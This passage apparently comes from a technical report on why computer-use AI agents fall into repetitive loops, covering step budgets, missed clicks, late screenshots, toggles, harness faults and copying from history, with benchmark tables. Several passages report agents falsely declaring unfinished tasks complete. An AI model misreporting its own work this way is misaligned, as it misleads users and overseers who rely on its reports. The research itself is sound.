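The formula assumes that p stays constant, which may be too optimistic. If earlier repetitions make the next one more likely, for reasons that a later section discusses, p falls as the loop continues. If p starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a tenth with every step, the chance of finishing is at most 0.38 with a budget of 50 steps and 0.40 with a budget of 100. No budget raises it noticeably above 0.40, because p soon becomes so small that extra steps add almost no chance of leaving the loop.

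But p can also rise, for example when a page finishes loading, a message arrives, or the harness drops the earlier repetitions from the history window. Someone with many logs can estimate p by dividing the number of loops that agents left by the total number of steps spent in loops. If 20 agents leave their loops and all the loops together take 1,000 steps, the estimate is 0.02. Separate estimates for the first ten steps of each loop and for later steps would show whether p changes.

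A larger step budget doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching the limit. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completes about 14 percent of tasks whether the budget is 150, 300 or 500 steps. With the largest budget, it uses only 95 steps per task on average, so the limit rarely affects it. Researchers studying loops in such an agent would learn little by raising the budget further.

### Effort on completed, failed and infeasible subgoals

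The total length of a run doesn't show where the agent got stuck. *OSWorld-Pro* breaks 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. An AI judge decides which subgoal each step aims at, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step makes progress toward it or completes it. The judge matches the human labels in 94.1 percent of cases when judging whether a subgoal was eventually completed, compared with 95.6 percent for an independent human reviewer.

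Wang and colleagues use these labels to calculate how many steps each model spends on a subgoal it completes, a feasible subgoal it fails, and a subgoal that the software or available files make impossible.

| Model | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.2% | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 |
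| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.8% | 5.3 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.2% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 78.2% | 7.3 | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9% | 8.1 | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0% | 5.1 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
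| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.9% | 6.3 | 12.3 | 32.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 52.5% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 42.7% | 6.4 | 62.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 29.0% | 5.5 | 9.9 | 12.5 |

Every model spends more steps on failed subgoals than on completed ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because difficult subgoals take longer and fail more often, but the gap varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5 spends about one and a half times as many steps on a failed subgoal as on a completed one, while Qwen 3.5 122B spends almost ten times as many. Four failed attempts as long as Qwen's would use up a 250-step budget.

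Agents that give up on failing subgoals sooner don't always complete more of them. Qwen 3.6 27B spends fewer than ten steps on a failed subgoal, about as few as Claude Opus 5, but completes only 29 percent of feasible subgoals. Claude Sonnet 5 stays with a failing subgoal almost three times as long as Opus 5 and completes a slightly larger share of subgoals. Its runs take more steps than those of Opus 5 (109 per task compared with 76) but cost less ($2.47 compared with $3.36). This doesn't prove that persistence caused the better result, and GPT-5.6 Sol does better than both with far fewer steps.

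An agent often can't know in advance whether more steps will help. Wang and colleagues give the example of a command hidden in one of several unopened submenus. Until the agent opens the right one, a feasible subgoal looks the same as an impossible one. Even the judge, which has the record of the whole run, is much less reliable on feasibility than on completion, so the last column of the table is less certain than the others.

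The human labels, which cover a separate set of recorded runs, show that agents kept trying longer when they made partial progress. Agents spent an average of 18.7 steps on subgoals where they made some progress but didn't finish, compared with 10.5 on feasible subgoals where they made none. Completed subgoals took an average of 6.2 steps and infeasible ones 18.8. Multiplying these averages by how often each outcome occurred suggests that about a third of the steps went to subgoals the agents never completed. Agents never attempted 23 percent of the subgoals. Because each subgoal depends on the one before, an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the rest.

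Even a successful run can contain a long stretch without progress. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A budget of 250 steps leaves room for such a stretch, but the run would have failed with a budget of 50.

### Surplus steps and slower steps

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measures how many steps a task needs. Two computer science students worked out short solutions to all 369 OSWorld tasks and checked them in the real environment. The paper compares these solutions with the runs of 16 agents and finds that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The extra steps include detours and inefficient methods as well as loops.

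The 2026 slides give a higher range of 2.7 to 4.3, but it probably doesn't measure steps alone. The slides use a revised score that also penalises steps spent in failed runs. Under this score, Agent S2 drops from a success rate of 41.4 percent to 15.6 percent, or to 9.6 percent if several actions that need no new screenshot count as one step. Dividing 41.4 by these two scores gives 2.7 and 4.3, so the higher range appears to reflect both slow successes and long failures.

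The original version keeps the two apart. A successful run's score is the number of necessary steps divided by the number the agent took, so finishing an eight-step task in 20 steps scores 0.4. A failed run's penalty is the share of the budget it used. The penalty is 0.2 for failing after 10 of 50 steps and 1 for looping until the end. Agent S2 with the model Gemini 2.5 has an average penalty of 0.26 across all tasks, or about 22 of 50 steps per failed run. Many of its failures must therefore have ended before the budget ran out.

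The penalty makes looping visible, but it also rewards an agent for giving up immediately. UI-TARS-72B-DPO has the smallest penalty of the 16 agents, at 0.16, yet it completes only 24.6 percent of the tasks. The penalty depends on the step budget, so a failure after 50 steps receives a penalty of 1 with a budget of 50 but only 0.5 with a budget of 100.

Steps late in a run can also take longer than early ones. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 on 37 tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long. Agent S2 sends the model the history of all previous steps, so the input grows throughout the run. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the total time. In one case, the agent successfully created a user account with restricted access, but took over 40 minutes and all 50 steps.

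Because of this growth, a loop late in a run takes up a larger share of the time than of the steps. If the time per step rises evenly to three times its initial value over a run of 50 steps, a loop that starts after step 12 and lasts until the end takes up 38 steps, which is 76 percent of the steps but about 85 percent of the time. A harness with a short history window avoids most of this growth. Even at a constant 20 to 30 seconds per step, a typical range according to the slides, the 38 steps would take 13 to 19 minutes.

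### A day and a half on a spreadsheet

Without a tight step limit, an agent can spend hours on something that hardly matters. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a project in which seven AI agents, each with its own Linux computer, had five days, working three hours a day, to complete as many games as possible. GPT-5 spent one and a half of those days, or about four and a half hours, making a spreadsheet of scores and trying to share it with the other agents. The spreadsheet had sensible column headings but little useful data.

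Much of the difficulty was in the "Share" window, where GPT-5 had to enter the other agents' email addresses. Older models had struggled with the same window in earlier projects. The account doesn't list individual actions, so we can't tell how much of the time GPT-5 spent in loops. The 15-hour limit didn't prevent it from spending almost a third of those hours on a side task. GPT-5 spent the rest of the week on the game Minesweeper and never came close to winning.

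Another agent, o3, spent almost the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. Its saved notes still contained old tasks about the spreadsheet, and it treated them as current. When the organisers reminded it of the goal, it played one game and then returned to the search. The formula gives only an upper limit partly because an agent can return to an unproductive activity after leaving it, as o3 did.

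Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem and gave up too soon. It tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them because it mistook its own errors with the controls for bugs in the games. AI Village told it to assume that the errors were its own, which improved its results for a while. A strict rule against repeated attempts would have helped GPT-5 and o3, but it might have made Gemini give up even sooner.

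### Stopping early or waiting for recovery

An operator who stops every loop after a few steps saves time but also ends some runs that would have succeeded. In the earlier example, where the budget is 50 steps, the loop starts after 12 and the task still needs 10, this trade-off depends on p. The table compares letting the run continue with stopping it after ten steps in the loop.

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance of finishing if the run continues | Chance of finishing if stopped after 10 loop steps | Average loop steps saved by stopping |
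|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Stopping early isn't worthwhile when p = 0.05, because it saves only nine steps on average and almost halves the chance of success, but when p = 0 it saves 28 steps without reducing that chance. The operator doesn't know p for the loop in progress, so it is hard to decide whether to stop.

The length of a loop gives some indication of whether the agent can leave it by itself. Suppose that the agent has a 5 percent chance of leaving at each step (p = 0.05) in half of all loops and can never leave the other half by itself. After ten steps, the agent could leave 37 percent of the loops still running. After 28 steps, it could leave only 19 percent. Waiting a little therefore helps to separate the two groups, even if p never changes within a loop.

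Agents sometimes recover from repetition, but how often depends on the task. In *Stop Going in Circles*, 44 of 134 runs in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, contained repeated steps, and 14 of those 44 still succeeded. In MapReader, another set of tasks, only 3 of the 64 runs with repeated steps succeeded. Stopping at the first repeated step would have prevented far more successes in ALFWorld than in MapReader, so a single cut-off for all tasks is hard to justify.

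The operator can also use the remaining steps for a new attempt. In the example, stopping after ten loop steps leaves 28 steps, and a run without a loop needs 22. With p = 0.01, restarting gives a better chance of success than waiting if the new attempt succeeds more than about 17 percent of the time. With p = 0.05, the threshold rises to about 60 percent. Restarting also requires restoring the application to its initial state, which is easy in a test environment but may be impossible once the agent has sent an email or submitted a form.

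## Causes in the screen, the click and the test setup

Retrying helps only if the cause of the loop doesn't come back. An agent that missed a small button by a few pixels may hit it next time, but a broken button will stop the agent on every attempt.

Many faults lead to repetition in much the same way. If an action doesn't change the screen, or the agent doesn't notice the change, the only difference at the next step is the agent's record of earlier steps. An agent whose model makes little use of that record is then likely to choose the same action again.

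### Clicks that miss their target

A grounding error can start a loop when the agent picks the right control but gives coordinates just outside it. The click has no effect, the next screenshot looks the same, and the agent tries again.

How long this lasts depends partly on whether the agent varies its aim. In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 676 macOS tasks, with a budget of 50 steps. In one run, GPT-5.4 needed five attempts to turn on a small switch in the Reminders application, shifting its click by one to six pixels between attempts. In another Reminders task, Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the same point in the sidebar more than ten times. It recognised that the clicks were failing but didn't find another approach.

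In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents on materials science software and inspected the runs of one model, Doubao-seed-1-8. About 30 percent of the GUI runs they inspected contained at least one grounding error. The agent recovered in half of these runs.

A click that misses one control may also hit another. In one of these runs, the agent had to arrange two spectra for comparison in Avantage, a program for analysing surface measurements. It kept clicking the wrong icons in a toolbar full of similar ones, and by step 40 it had opened 19 data grids. Each new grid changed the screen, so a rule based on recurring screens could easily miss this repetition.

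Grounding errors are much more common in some types of software than in others. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini. They found a grounding error rate of 27.5 percent on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 70 percent on 50 web tasks, and they attribute the higher rate to the many small targets on web pages. The judge could label a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning named the correct target. Someone reading a log can apply the same test by comparing the stated target with the position of the click.

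Choi and colleagues distinguish four types of failure. They also tested giving the agent full screenshots from similar situations in past runs as memory. The table gives the rates on the OSWorld tasks.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Without past screenshots | With past screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or the result | 82.6% | 75.0% |
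| Misread screen | The agent gets the visible state wrong | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Hidden operation | The agent doesn't find a command that is not on the screen, such as one in a closed menu | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Grounding error | The click misses the intended target | 27.5% | 36.1% |

Choi and colleagues call hidden operations the dominant failure on OSWorld, although two other types have higher rates in their results. A run can receive several labels, and the rates measured without past screenshots add up to about 250 percent, an average of two and a half labels per run. Looking for a single cause is therefore often misleading. An agent may miss a button, assume that the click worked and then misread the next screen, which would count as three types of failure.

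The researchers didn't count loops, so the table can't show which type leads to repetition most often. But grounding errors rose from 27.5 to 36.1 percent with the same model and tasks, so the extra images alone seem to have made the model's clicks less accurate. A redesigned memory system that replaced the full screenshots with small crops of the relevant area raised task success by a third.

### Text that never reaches the field

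When an agent types while the wrong window or field has keyboard focus, the intended field stays empty, and the agent types the text again.

Fu and colleagues describe problems with text input and focus as the most pervasive failure among agents that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They judged this from reading the logs, and they give example cases rather than frequencies. In the most extreme case of repetition, Qwen3-VL-32B issued the same file-search command 40 times in a row, from step 11 until the budget ran out at step 50. Fu and colleagues conclude that the terminal window didn't have focus and that the model couldn't tell this from the screenshots.

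The log records the 40 repetitions, but lost focus is only one possible explanation for them. A search command that finds no files also prints nothing, so an agent could see no output even if the terminal had focus. The screenshots should help distinguish the two explanations, because a terminal normally displays a command it receives.

Focus can also change halfway through a word, because the harness in this study types one character at a time. Text can also reach the right field but mix with what is already there. GPT-5.4 once tried to replace a table's title and produced "Tabatable 111le 1", because its command to select the old title hadn't selected all of it. Repeating the same two actions after such an error could add more text, so the loop would change the screen at every step while making the document worse.

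### Screenshots taken too early

A harness usually waits a short time after each action before it takes the next screenshot. If the application needs longer, the screenshot shows the old screen and a successful click looks like a failed one, so the agent clicks again. By then the new page may have loaded, and the second click lands on whatever is now at that position.

*GUITester* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from a system that searches phone apps for defects. The agent, which used the model UI-TARS-72B, had to open an article in the property app Zillow. It clicked "Read more", but the page didn't load within the three seconds the system allowed. The agent then wrote that it needed to wait for the page, but it clicked near the top left corner of the screen. It then clicked "Read more" again. When the page still hadn't loaded, the system reported the link as defective.

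Gao and colleagues attribute the false report to slow loading but don't discuss the click in the corner. UI-TARS probably clicked there because it had no action for waiting. Its permitted actions in this set-up included clicking, typing, scrolling and going back, while the other models in the study could also wait. Many phone applications have a back arrow in the top left corner, so the click may have closed the page the agent was waiting for. That would explain why the "Read more" link was available again at the next step. An agent that continued in this way would keep opening and leaving the same page until its budget ran out.

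Longer waits make this less likely but slow down every run. Gao and colleagues observed pages that took six to seven seconds to load. Waiting seven seconds instead of three after every action would add more than three minutes to a run of 50 steps. A harness can avoid much of this delay by waiting only until the screen stops changing, but a page with a video or animated advertisement may never stop changing.

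Sometimes the screen stays out of date however long the agent waits. AgentS3, one of the agent systems in *MacAgentBench*, can use code to edit files that are open on the screen. According to its instructions, the open window may keep showing the old content until the agent closes and reopens the whole application. An agent that doesn't do this could keep repeating an edit that has already succeeded.

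### Changes the agent doesn't notice

An agent may overlook the result of an action even when the screenshot shows it. A thin border around a text box or a slightly darker button takes up only a small part of the image. An agent that misses such a change concludes that nothing happened and repeats the action.

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) built *Desktop-Delta Bench* to test whether models can work out what an action changed. The benchmark contains 2,013 human-checked examples from recorded work on Linux computers, across about 15 applications. They tested eight model families and found consistent gaps in this ability. They point out that the next screenshot may arrive late, be partly covered by another window, or show an unrelated change that a model can mistake for progress.

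The benchmark uses recorded material, so a wrong answer has no consequences and the model can't enter a loop. Pillai and colleagues therefore measure only how well models recognise changes. The link between a missed change and a repeated action is an inference. They are mostly concerned with the opposite mistake, in which the model sees progress that didn't happen. This would more often make an agent move on too early than repeat itself.

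Misread screens were also common when Choi and colleagues examined single actions on AgentNetBench, which uses recorded screenshots instead of a live application. They were the most frequent type of failure, at 45.1 percent. An application responding slowly during the test can't have caused these errors. In a live run, someone can often tell whether the screen updated late or the agent overlooked a change by checking whether the change is visible in the screenshot. This check is less reliable for a blinking cursor, which is absent from some screenshots even when the field is active.

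### Controls that reverse themselves

Misreading is more harmful with a switch because a second click undoes the first. *See, Think, Act* distinguishes two errors, neither of which is a loop by itself: the agent leaves a switch alone when it should change it, or clicks a switch that is already in the right position.

Whether the agent loops depends on what it sees after the click. Suppose the task requires the switch to be on, and the agent clicks whenever it reads the switch as off and stops when it reads it as on.

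| How the agent reads the switch | Switch starts off | Switch starts on |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | One click, ends on | No click, stays on |
| Always as the opposite | No click, stays off | One click, ends off |
| Always as off | Clicks until the budget runs out | Clicks until the budget runs out |
| One screenshot late | Two clicks, ends off | No click, stays on |

An agent that always confuses on and off clicks at most once and leaves the switch in the wrong position. Only the agent that sees every position as off keeps clicking indefinitely. This could happen if the switch has an unusual design that looks grey in both positions, or if the agent assumes that its last click failed and doesn't look closely. The late screenshot leads the agent to click once unnecessarily and then wrongly believe that it succeeded. It would also cause a loop if the agent checked the switch again before finishing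 and found it off.

Keyboard shortcuts can work the same way. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the agent had to create a bookmark folder in a browser but pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which shows or hides the bookmarks bar. The right command was not visible on the screen. Repeating the shortcut would only have toggled the bar.

*See, Think, Act* reports that better prompts don't reliably correct errors with switches. It proposes training the model to identify the switch's current position, work out the position the user wants, and click only if the two differ. This should prevent both errors if the model reads the switch correctly. An agent that always sees the switch as off would still click forever when the user wants it on, even if it compared the two positions correctly.

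### Controls that don't work

Sometimes the agent clicks in the right place at the right time, but the application doesn't respond. To study such cases, Gao and colleagues collected 26 real defects from 12 Android applications and wrote 143 tasks that lead an agent to them. They told the agents to look out for defects and report them.

GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, two families of models that operate interfaces, often repeated the same action on an unresponsive control until a termination rule ended the run. In a to-do application with a dead "Goto" button, GUI-Owl-32B made the same swipe three times, and MAI-UI-8B clicked the target area several times. These are individual cases, and Gao and colleagues don't report what share of the runs contained loops.

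The same unresponsive control can cause different failures. In a car diagnostics application, one menu item didn't respond. GUI-Owl-32B tried it only twice, then wrongly declared the task complete. Mobile-Agent-V3, a system of several cooperating agents, clicked it several times and then, for no apparent reason, went to the phone's home screen, which had nothing to do with the task.

The best existing model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, identified only about 22 percent of the defects involving unresponsive controls in a single attempt, and GUI-Owl-7B identified none. The unreported defects include cases in which the agent never reached the control or found a way around it. Gao and colleagues conclude from the agents' reasoning that agents tend to blame their own clicks when nothing happens.

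This assumption is often sensible, at least at first. Suppose that 1 percent of buttons are broken and an agent misses a working button 10 percent of the time. After one click without effect, the chance that the button is broken is about 9 percent. After two it is 50 percent, and after three it is 91 percent. It is therefore reasonable for the agent to try once or twice more, but not ten times.

The calculation assumes that each click has an independent chance of missing. An agent that sends the same coordinates every time learns almost nothing from the second click, because a wrong position will fail again just as a broken button would. Clicking the middle of the button or using the keyboard gives much better evidence of whether the position or the button is at fault.

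### Faults in the harness and the test environment

The harness can turn a correct answer from the model into a wrong click. Some models give positions on a fixed grid, whatever the size of the real screen. In *MacAgentBench*, for example, the instructions for the GUI-Owl-1.5 models describe the screen as 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. For a screen W pixels wide and H pixels high, the harness must convert the model's answer:

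x on screen = x from model × W / 1000

y on screen = y from model × H / 1000

If the harness leaves out this conversion on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, the size of the error depends on where the button is. For a button at (1536, 216), the model correctly outputs (800, 200), and the harness clicks 736 pixels too far left. For a button at (96, 54), the model outputs (50, 50), and the click is only 46 pixels off horizontally, so it may still hit a wide button. In every run, the agent can then use menus on the left but misses everything on the right. Ordinary grounding errors would rarely be this regular. Fu and colleagues don't report this kind of fault, but anyone who connects a new model to a harness should check for it.

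The harness also determines what else the agent can do when a click fails. Fu and colleagues ran the same models in several systems. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2 percent of tasks with screenshots, mouse and keyboard alone, and 66.9 percent in AgentS3. Its average run shortened from 27.1 to 10.0 steps. Success rose most in productivity programs such as Notes and Pages, from 18.3 to 68.8 percent.

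Part of this gain may come from better clicks, because AgentS3 uses a separate model to find the coordinates. But AgentS3 can also run code, which avoids many problems with focus, and it checks for repeated actions. The comparison can't separate these effects. GPT-5.4 scored 58.4 percent in the simple system and 58.9 percent in AgentS3, so the effect of the harness depends strongly on the model.

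Some tests start in a state that can trap an agent in a loop. In *MatToolBench*, the program JADE opens with a file-loading window that accepts only reference patterns, not the data files the tasks require. An agent that tries to load its file there gets stuck, and the normal instructions include a hint to close the window first. When Wu and colleagues removed this and their other hints about the software, the success rate of Doubao-seed-1-8 in JADE fell from 25 to 5 percent, or from five of the 20 tasks to one. They name the window as the main problem, but the loss of the other hints may explain part of the drop.

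A task can also be impossible because something is missing from the test computer. In another JADE run, the agent completed its analysis and then tried to print the report to a PDF file, but the computer had no printer, not even a virtual one. Wu and colleagues classify this as a gap in the agent's knowledge, but it seems fairer to call it a fault in the test environment, since the agent had no obvious way to know this before it tried to print. The error message appeared at step 49 of 50, so the agent had no time to fall into a loop. With more steps left, it might have tried to print again, and Wang and colleagues' results for infeasible subgoals suggest that some models would have kept trying for a long time.

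A harness fault can also end a run early instead of causing repetition. OpenClaw, another system in *MacAgentBench*, requires a command format that the InternVL3.5 models couldn't produce. The models completed no tasks, and their runs ended after an average of one step.

### Which causes fit the example log

In the 20-step log from the first section, the agent repeatedly double-clicks a slide title to open it and presses Escape to close it. The title opens every time, which rules out several causes.

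| Cause | Could it produce the double-clicks and Escapes? |
|---|---|
| Click misses its target | No, because every double-click opens the title |
| Text goes to the wrong place | Not by itself, because the agent never types |
| Screenshot taken too early | Yes, if the title still looks closed after each double-click |
| Agent overlooks the change | Yes, for the same reason |
| Control reverses itself | Only in part, because the agent uses a different action to close the title |
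| Control doesn't work | No, because the title responds every time |
| Wrongly scaled coordinates | No, because the double-clicks land on the title |
| Harness drops part of a response | Yes, if the agent tries to type in the same response as the double-click |

An early screenshot could produce the sequence as follows. The agent double-clicks the title, but the screenshot captures the screen before the text field opens. The agent assumes the double-click went wrong and presses Escape to return to a clean state, which closes the field that has since opened. The next screenshot correctly shows a closed title, and the agent starts again. It opens the title seven times without ever seeing it open. If the screenshots do show an open field, the agent must have overlooked it or had another reason to press Escape.

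A harness that executes only one action per response could have the same effect. The agent might respond with a double-click followed by typing "Final", and the harness would carry out only the double-click. The agent would then see the title open for editing but still reading "Draft", press Escape and try again. A log of only the executed actions would not show the attempt to type, which is a good reason to keep the model's complete responses.

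The right-click and the scrolling in steps 11 to 14 have other possible explanations. The agent may have right-clicked on a blank area to look for a hidden command for editing the title, or it may have aimed at the title and missed. Scrolling down and up could be a substitute for waiting, much like the click in the Zillow run. But the agent gave no purpose for either action in its reasoning, so the log provides no reason to prefer these explanations.

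Even the causes that fit the cycle explain only part of it. A late or misread screenshot can lead the agent to treat the title as closed, but it doesn't explain why the agent repeats the same pair of actions seven times despite having a record of its earlier double-clicks. A person would probably try something else after two or three attempts.

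## Causes in the model: history, copying and training

In the simplest case, an agent continues a failed sequence because its model receives the same input again and gives the same answer.

### When the same input comes back

A model normally samples its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable token instead. The action then depends only on the goal g, the current screen oₜ and the stored history mₜ:

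aₜ = f(g, oₜ, mₜ)

An endless loop follows from three premises:

1. The same input always leads the model to the same response.
2. The same action in the same application state always leads to the same next state, and the harness always builds the next input in the same way.
3. At some step, the application's state and the model's whole input are exactly what they were n steps earlier.

If all three hold, the agent takes the same action as n steps earlier, the application responds in the same way, and the agent's next input matches too. The agent therefore keeps repeating the n actions until the budget runs out. The application's state includes hidden state, such as whether a page is still loading in the background, so repeating a click on an identical screen can produce a different result.

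In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each of their text prompts three times with greedy decoding and got identical output each time, which offers some support for the first premise.

An agent that sees only the current screenshot can enter such a loop as soon as the application returns to an earlier state. A history window delays this, because the input still contains steps from before the loop. Suppose the agent in the 20-step example log sees its last four screenshots and responses. At step 7, all four come from the cycle of double-clicks and Escapes. If the agent words its responses identically each time, its input at step 9 is the same as at step 7, and the cycle should continue. But the agent right-clicks at step 11, so at least one assumption was false. The model may have sampled its actions, or the wording of its reasoning may have varied.

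Any difference between repetitions removes the guarantee that the loop continues, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop ends.

| What differs | Why the agent may repeat the action anyway |
|---|---|
| Sampling can pick a different token | The repeated action may have almost all of the probability |
| A clock in the screenshot advances | A few changed pixels may not affect the answer |
| The harness shows a step counter | The model may not have learned to change its approach when steps run low |
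| The history grows with every step | The record of earlier repetitions may encourage another one |

Fu and colleagues found 40 identical search commands in one run. If the model gave the repeated action a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance of 39 repetitions after the first command would be under 2 percent. With a probability of 0.99, it would be 68 percent. The run therefore suggests that the model gave other actions very little probability, or that it didn't sample at all.

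Operators control randomness with a setting called *temperature*. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 95 and 5 percent at temperature 1, the less likely one falls to 0.3 percent at temperature 0.5. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0.8 in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, partly to avoid deterministic loops.

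Some recent agents have a history that keeps growing. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that receives at most 20 screenshots but keeps the text of its earlier reasoning and actions. The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also drops old screenshots but keeps its text record until the harness condenses it. As long as the text grows, the complete input can't recur, so the determinism argument doesn't explain loops in these agents. Their models must be producing the same actions from different inputs.

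### Too little history

An agent without history can't tell that it has already tried something. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared agents given zero, one or four past screenshots. In one run without history, the agent kept clicking the same menu items. One past screenshot substantially improved every model's results, and four improved them further. The looping agent had no earlier actions in its input, so loops can occur without copying.

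Lee and Choi tested the same three history lengths with a limit of 50 steps, and their results were less encouraging. Loops and false declarations of success remained the most common failures in nearly all settings. A longer history kept some runs from reaching the step limit, but more of them then ended in a false declaration of success instead of a real success. Qwen3-VL looped more often, while OpenCUA more often stopped too early.

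Plain screenshots of past steps also don't show where the agent clicked, which makes it harder to connect a click with its result. The harness in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* therefore marks each past action on the screenshot taken before that action.

Agents given a record of their past actions don't always use it. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more than 200 phone tasks with a limit of 15 steps. One task was to find apartments in New York City and filter for three bedrooms. Qwen2.5-VL-72B applied the filter correctly, then kept clicking the filter button as if it hadn't. Specialised GUI models often clicked a search box that was already active, because the screen looked nearly the same before and after the first click.

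Yang and colleagues ended a run early if the agent gave the same action five times in a row. They report the share of failed runs that ended without the agent declaring the task complete, and the share of those that ended because of this rule. Multiplying the two gives the share of all failed runs that ended in five identical actions.

| Model | Failed runs without a declaration | Of these, stopped for repetition | Share of all failed runs |
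|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.3% | 67.1% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.7% | 63.7% | 60% |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.2% | 77.9% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 49.6% | 45% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 98.0% | 43.8% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.5% | 50.0% | 36% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 15% |

The last column leaves out cycles of two or more actions and may include some purposeful scrolling. GUI-R1-3B has the lowest share mainly because it declared most of its failed tasks complete. Yang and colleagues attribute the repetition to poor attention to past actions, but they didn't vary the history to test this. An agent that misreads the search box could also produce the same five clicks.

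*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) reports that agents whose reasoning covers only the current screen did worse as tasks became longer. Supplying more screenshots is only a partial remedy, since earlier research reviewed in *ReVision* (2026) found diminishing returns from a longer visual history.

### Too much history

A long history can also cause repetition, because a language model tends to continue the patterns in its input. This is useful when the input contains good examples, but an agent's input also contains its own earlier responses, and the model can copy these even if they failed.

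Wan and colleagues studied this in eight text environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping. They varied how many rounds the model saw, where a round is one observation and the response to it. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-8B.

| Rounds in the input | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 |
| 3 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 64.9 |
| 7 | 63.8 |
| 11 | 60.7 |
| All | 54.4 |
| Grows to 11, then drops back to 1 | 68.9 |

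Keeping three, six or seven rounds of history makes little difference, but keeping the full history is clearly worse. In the maze, Qwen3-8B scored 39 with the full history and 74 with six rounds. The best method periodically cleared almost the whole history. It beat the six-round window even though the average input length was about the same, so length alone can't explain the result.

The effect depends on the model and the task. With GPT-4o-mini, keeping the full history scored only 1.4 points lower on average than keeping the last six rounds, and it scored higher on household tasks (62.0 against 52.5) and online shopping (45.5 against 37.8). These tasks may depend more on information from early in the run, which a short window discards.

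Wan and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When the model wrote a token, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its previous responses. Attention to its own responses grew as the history got longer, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same. This fits the model copying itself, although attention patterns don't prove what caused an action.

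*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) suggests that this copying doesn't depend on the quality of the earlier material. In the study, GPT-4o rated how closely a model's final answer in a text conversation followed its previous response. Most answers followed it closely, and the ratings were statistically indistinguishable whether the earlier material was good or bad. If GUI agents behave the same way, an agent with five failed clicks in its history could be more likely to repeat the click.

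Neither study used screenshots, so this explanation remains a hypothesis for clicks. The screenshots between an agent's responses might weaken the copying, or the near-identical images in a loop might strengthen it. The two GUI comparisons above include at most four past screenshots, well below the point at which Qwen3-8B's scores fell in the text environments.

### How repetition sustains itself in text

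Researchers have studied repetition in ordinary text generation for longer than in agents. One explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a model that each compute their own pattern of attention. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the latest text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps the model complete a name it has seen before, but it also makes a repeated sentence more likely to continue.

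Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether all repetition works this way. They gave Pythia, a family of small language models, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, 82 percent of the continuations became repetitive. They built a second set of prompts that already contained the repeated passage twice, so that the model produced exactly the same repetition for a different reason.

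The output was identical in both conditions, but the probabilities differed. After the human-written text, the model gave its output a high probability from the first cycle. After the prompts with a repeated passage, the probability began much lower and rose with each cycle. Some attention heads favoured the repetition in both conditions, while others did so in only one. Most heads contributed a little to the repetition after the human-written text, whereas a few worked against it after the other prompts. The analysis measured what each head favoured without removing any heads, so it doesn't show which heads are necessary for the repetition. Still, it is good evidence that identical repetitions can have different internal causes.

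Xu and colleagues found that some attention heads lock onto the most recent, repetitive part of the text. When their program detected this and removed the repeated passages from the model's working memory, the share of runs with loops fell by more than 90 percentage points. So on their prompts, which they designed to cause loops, the repeated text played an important part in keeping the loops going, though it didn't necessarily start them.

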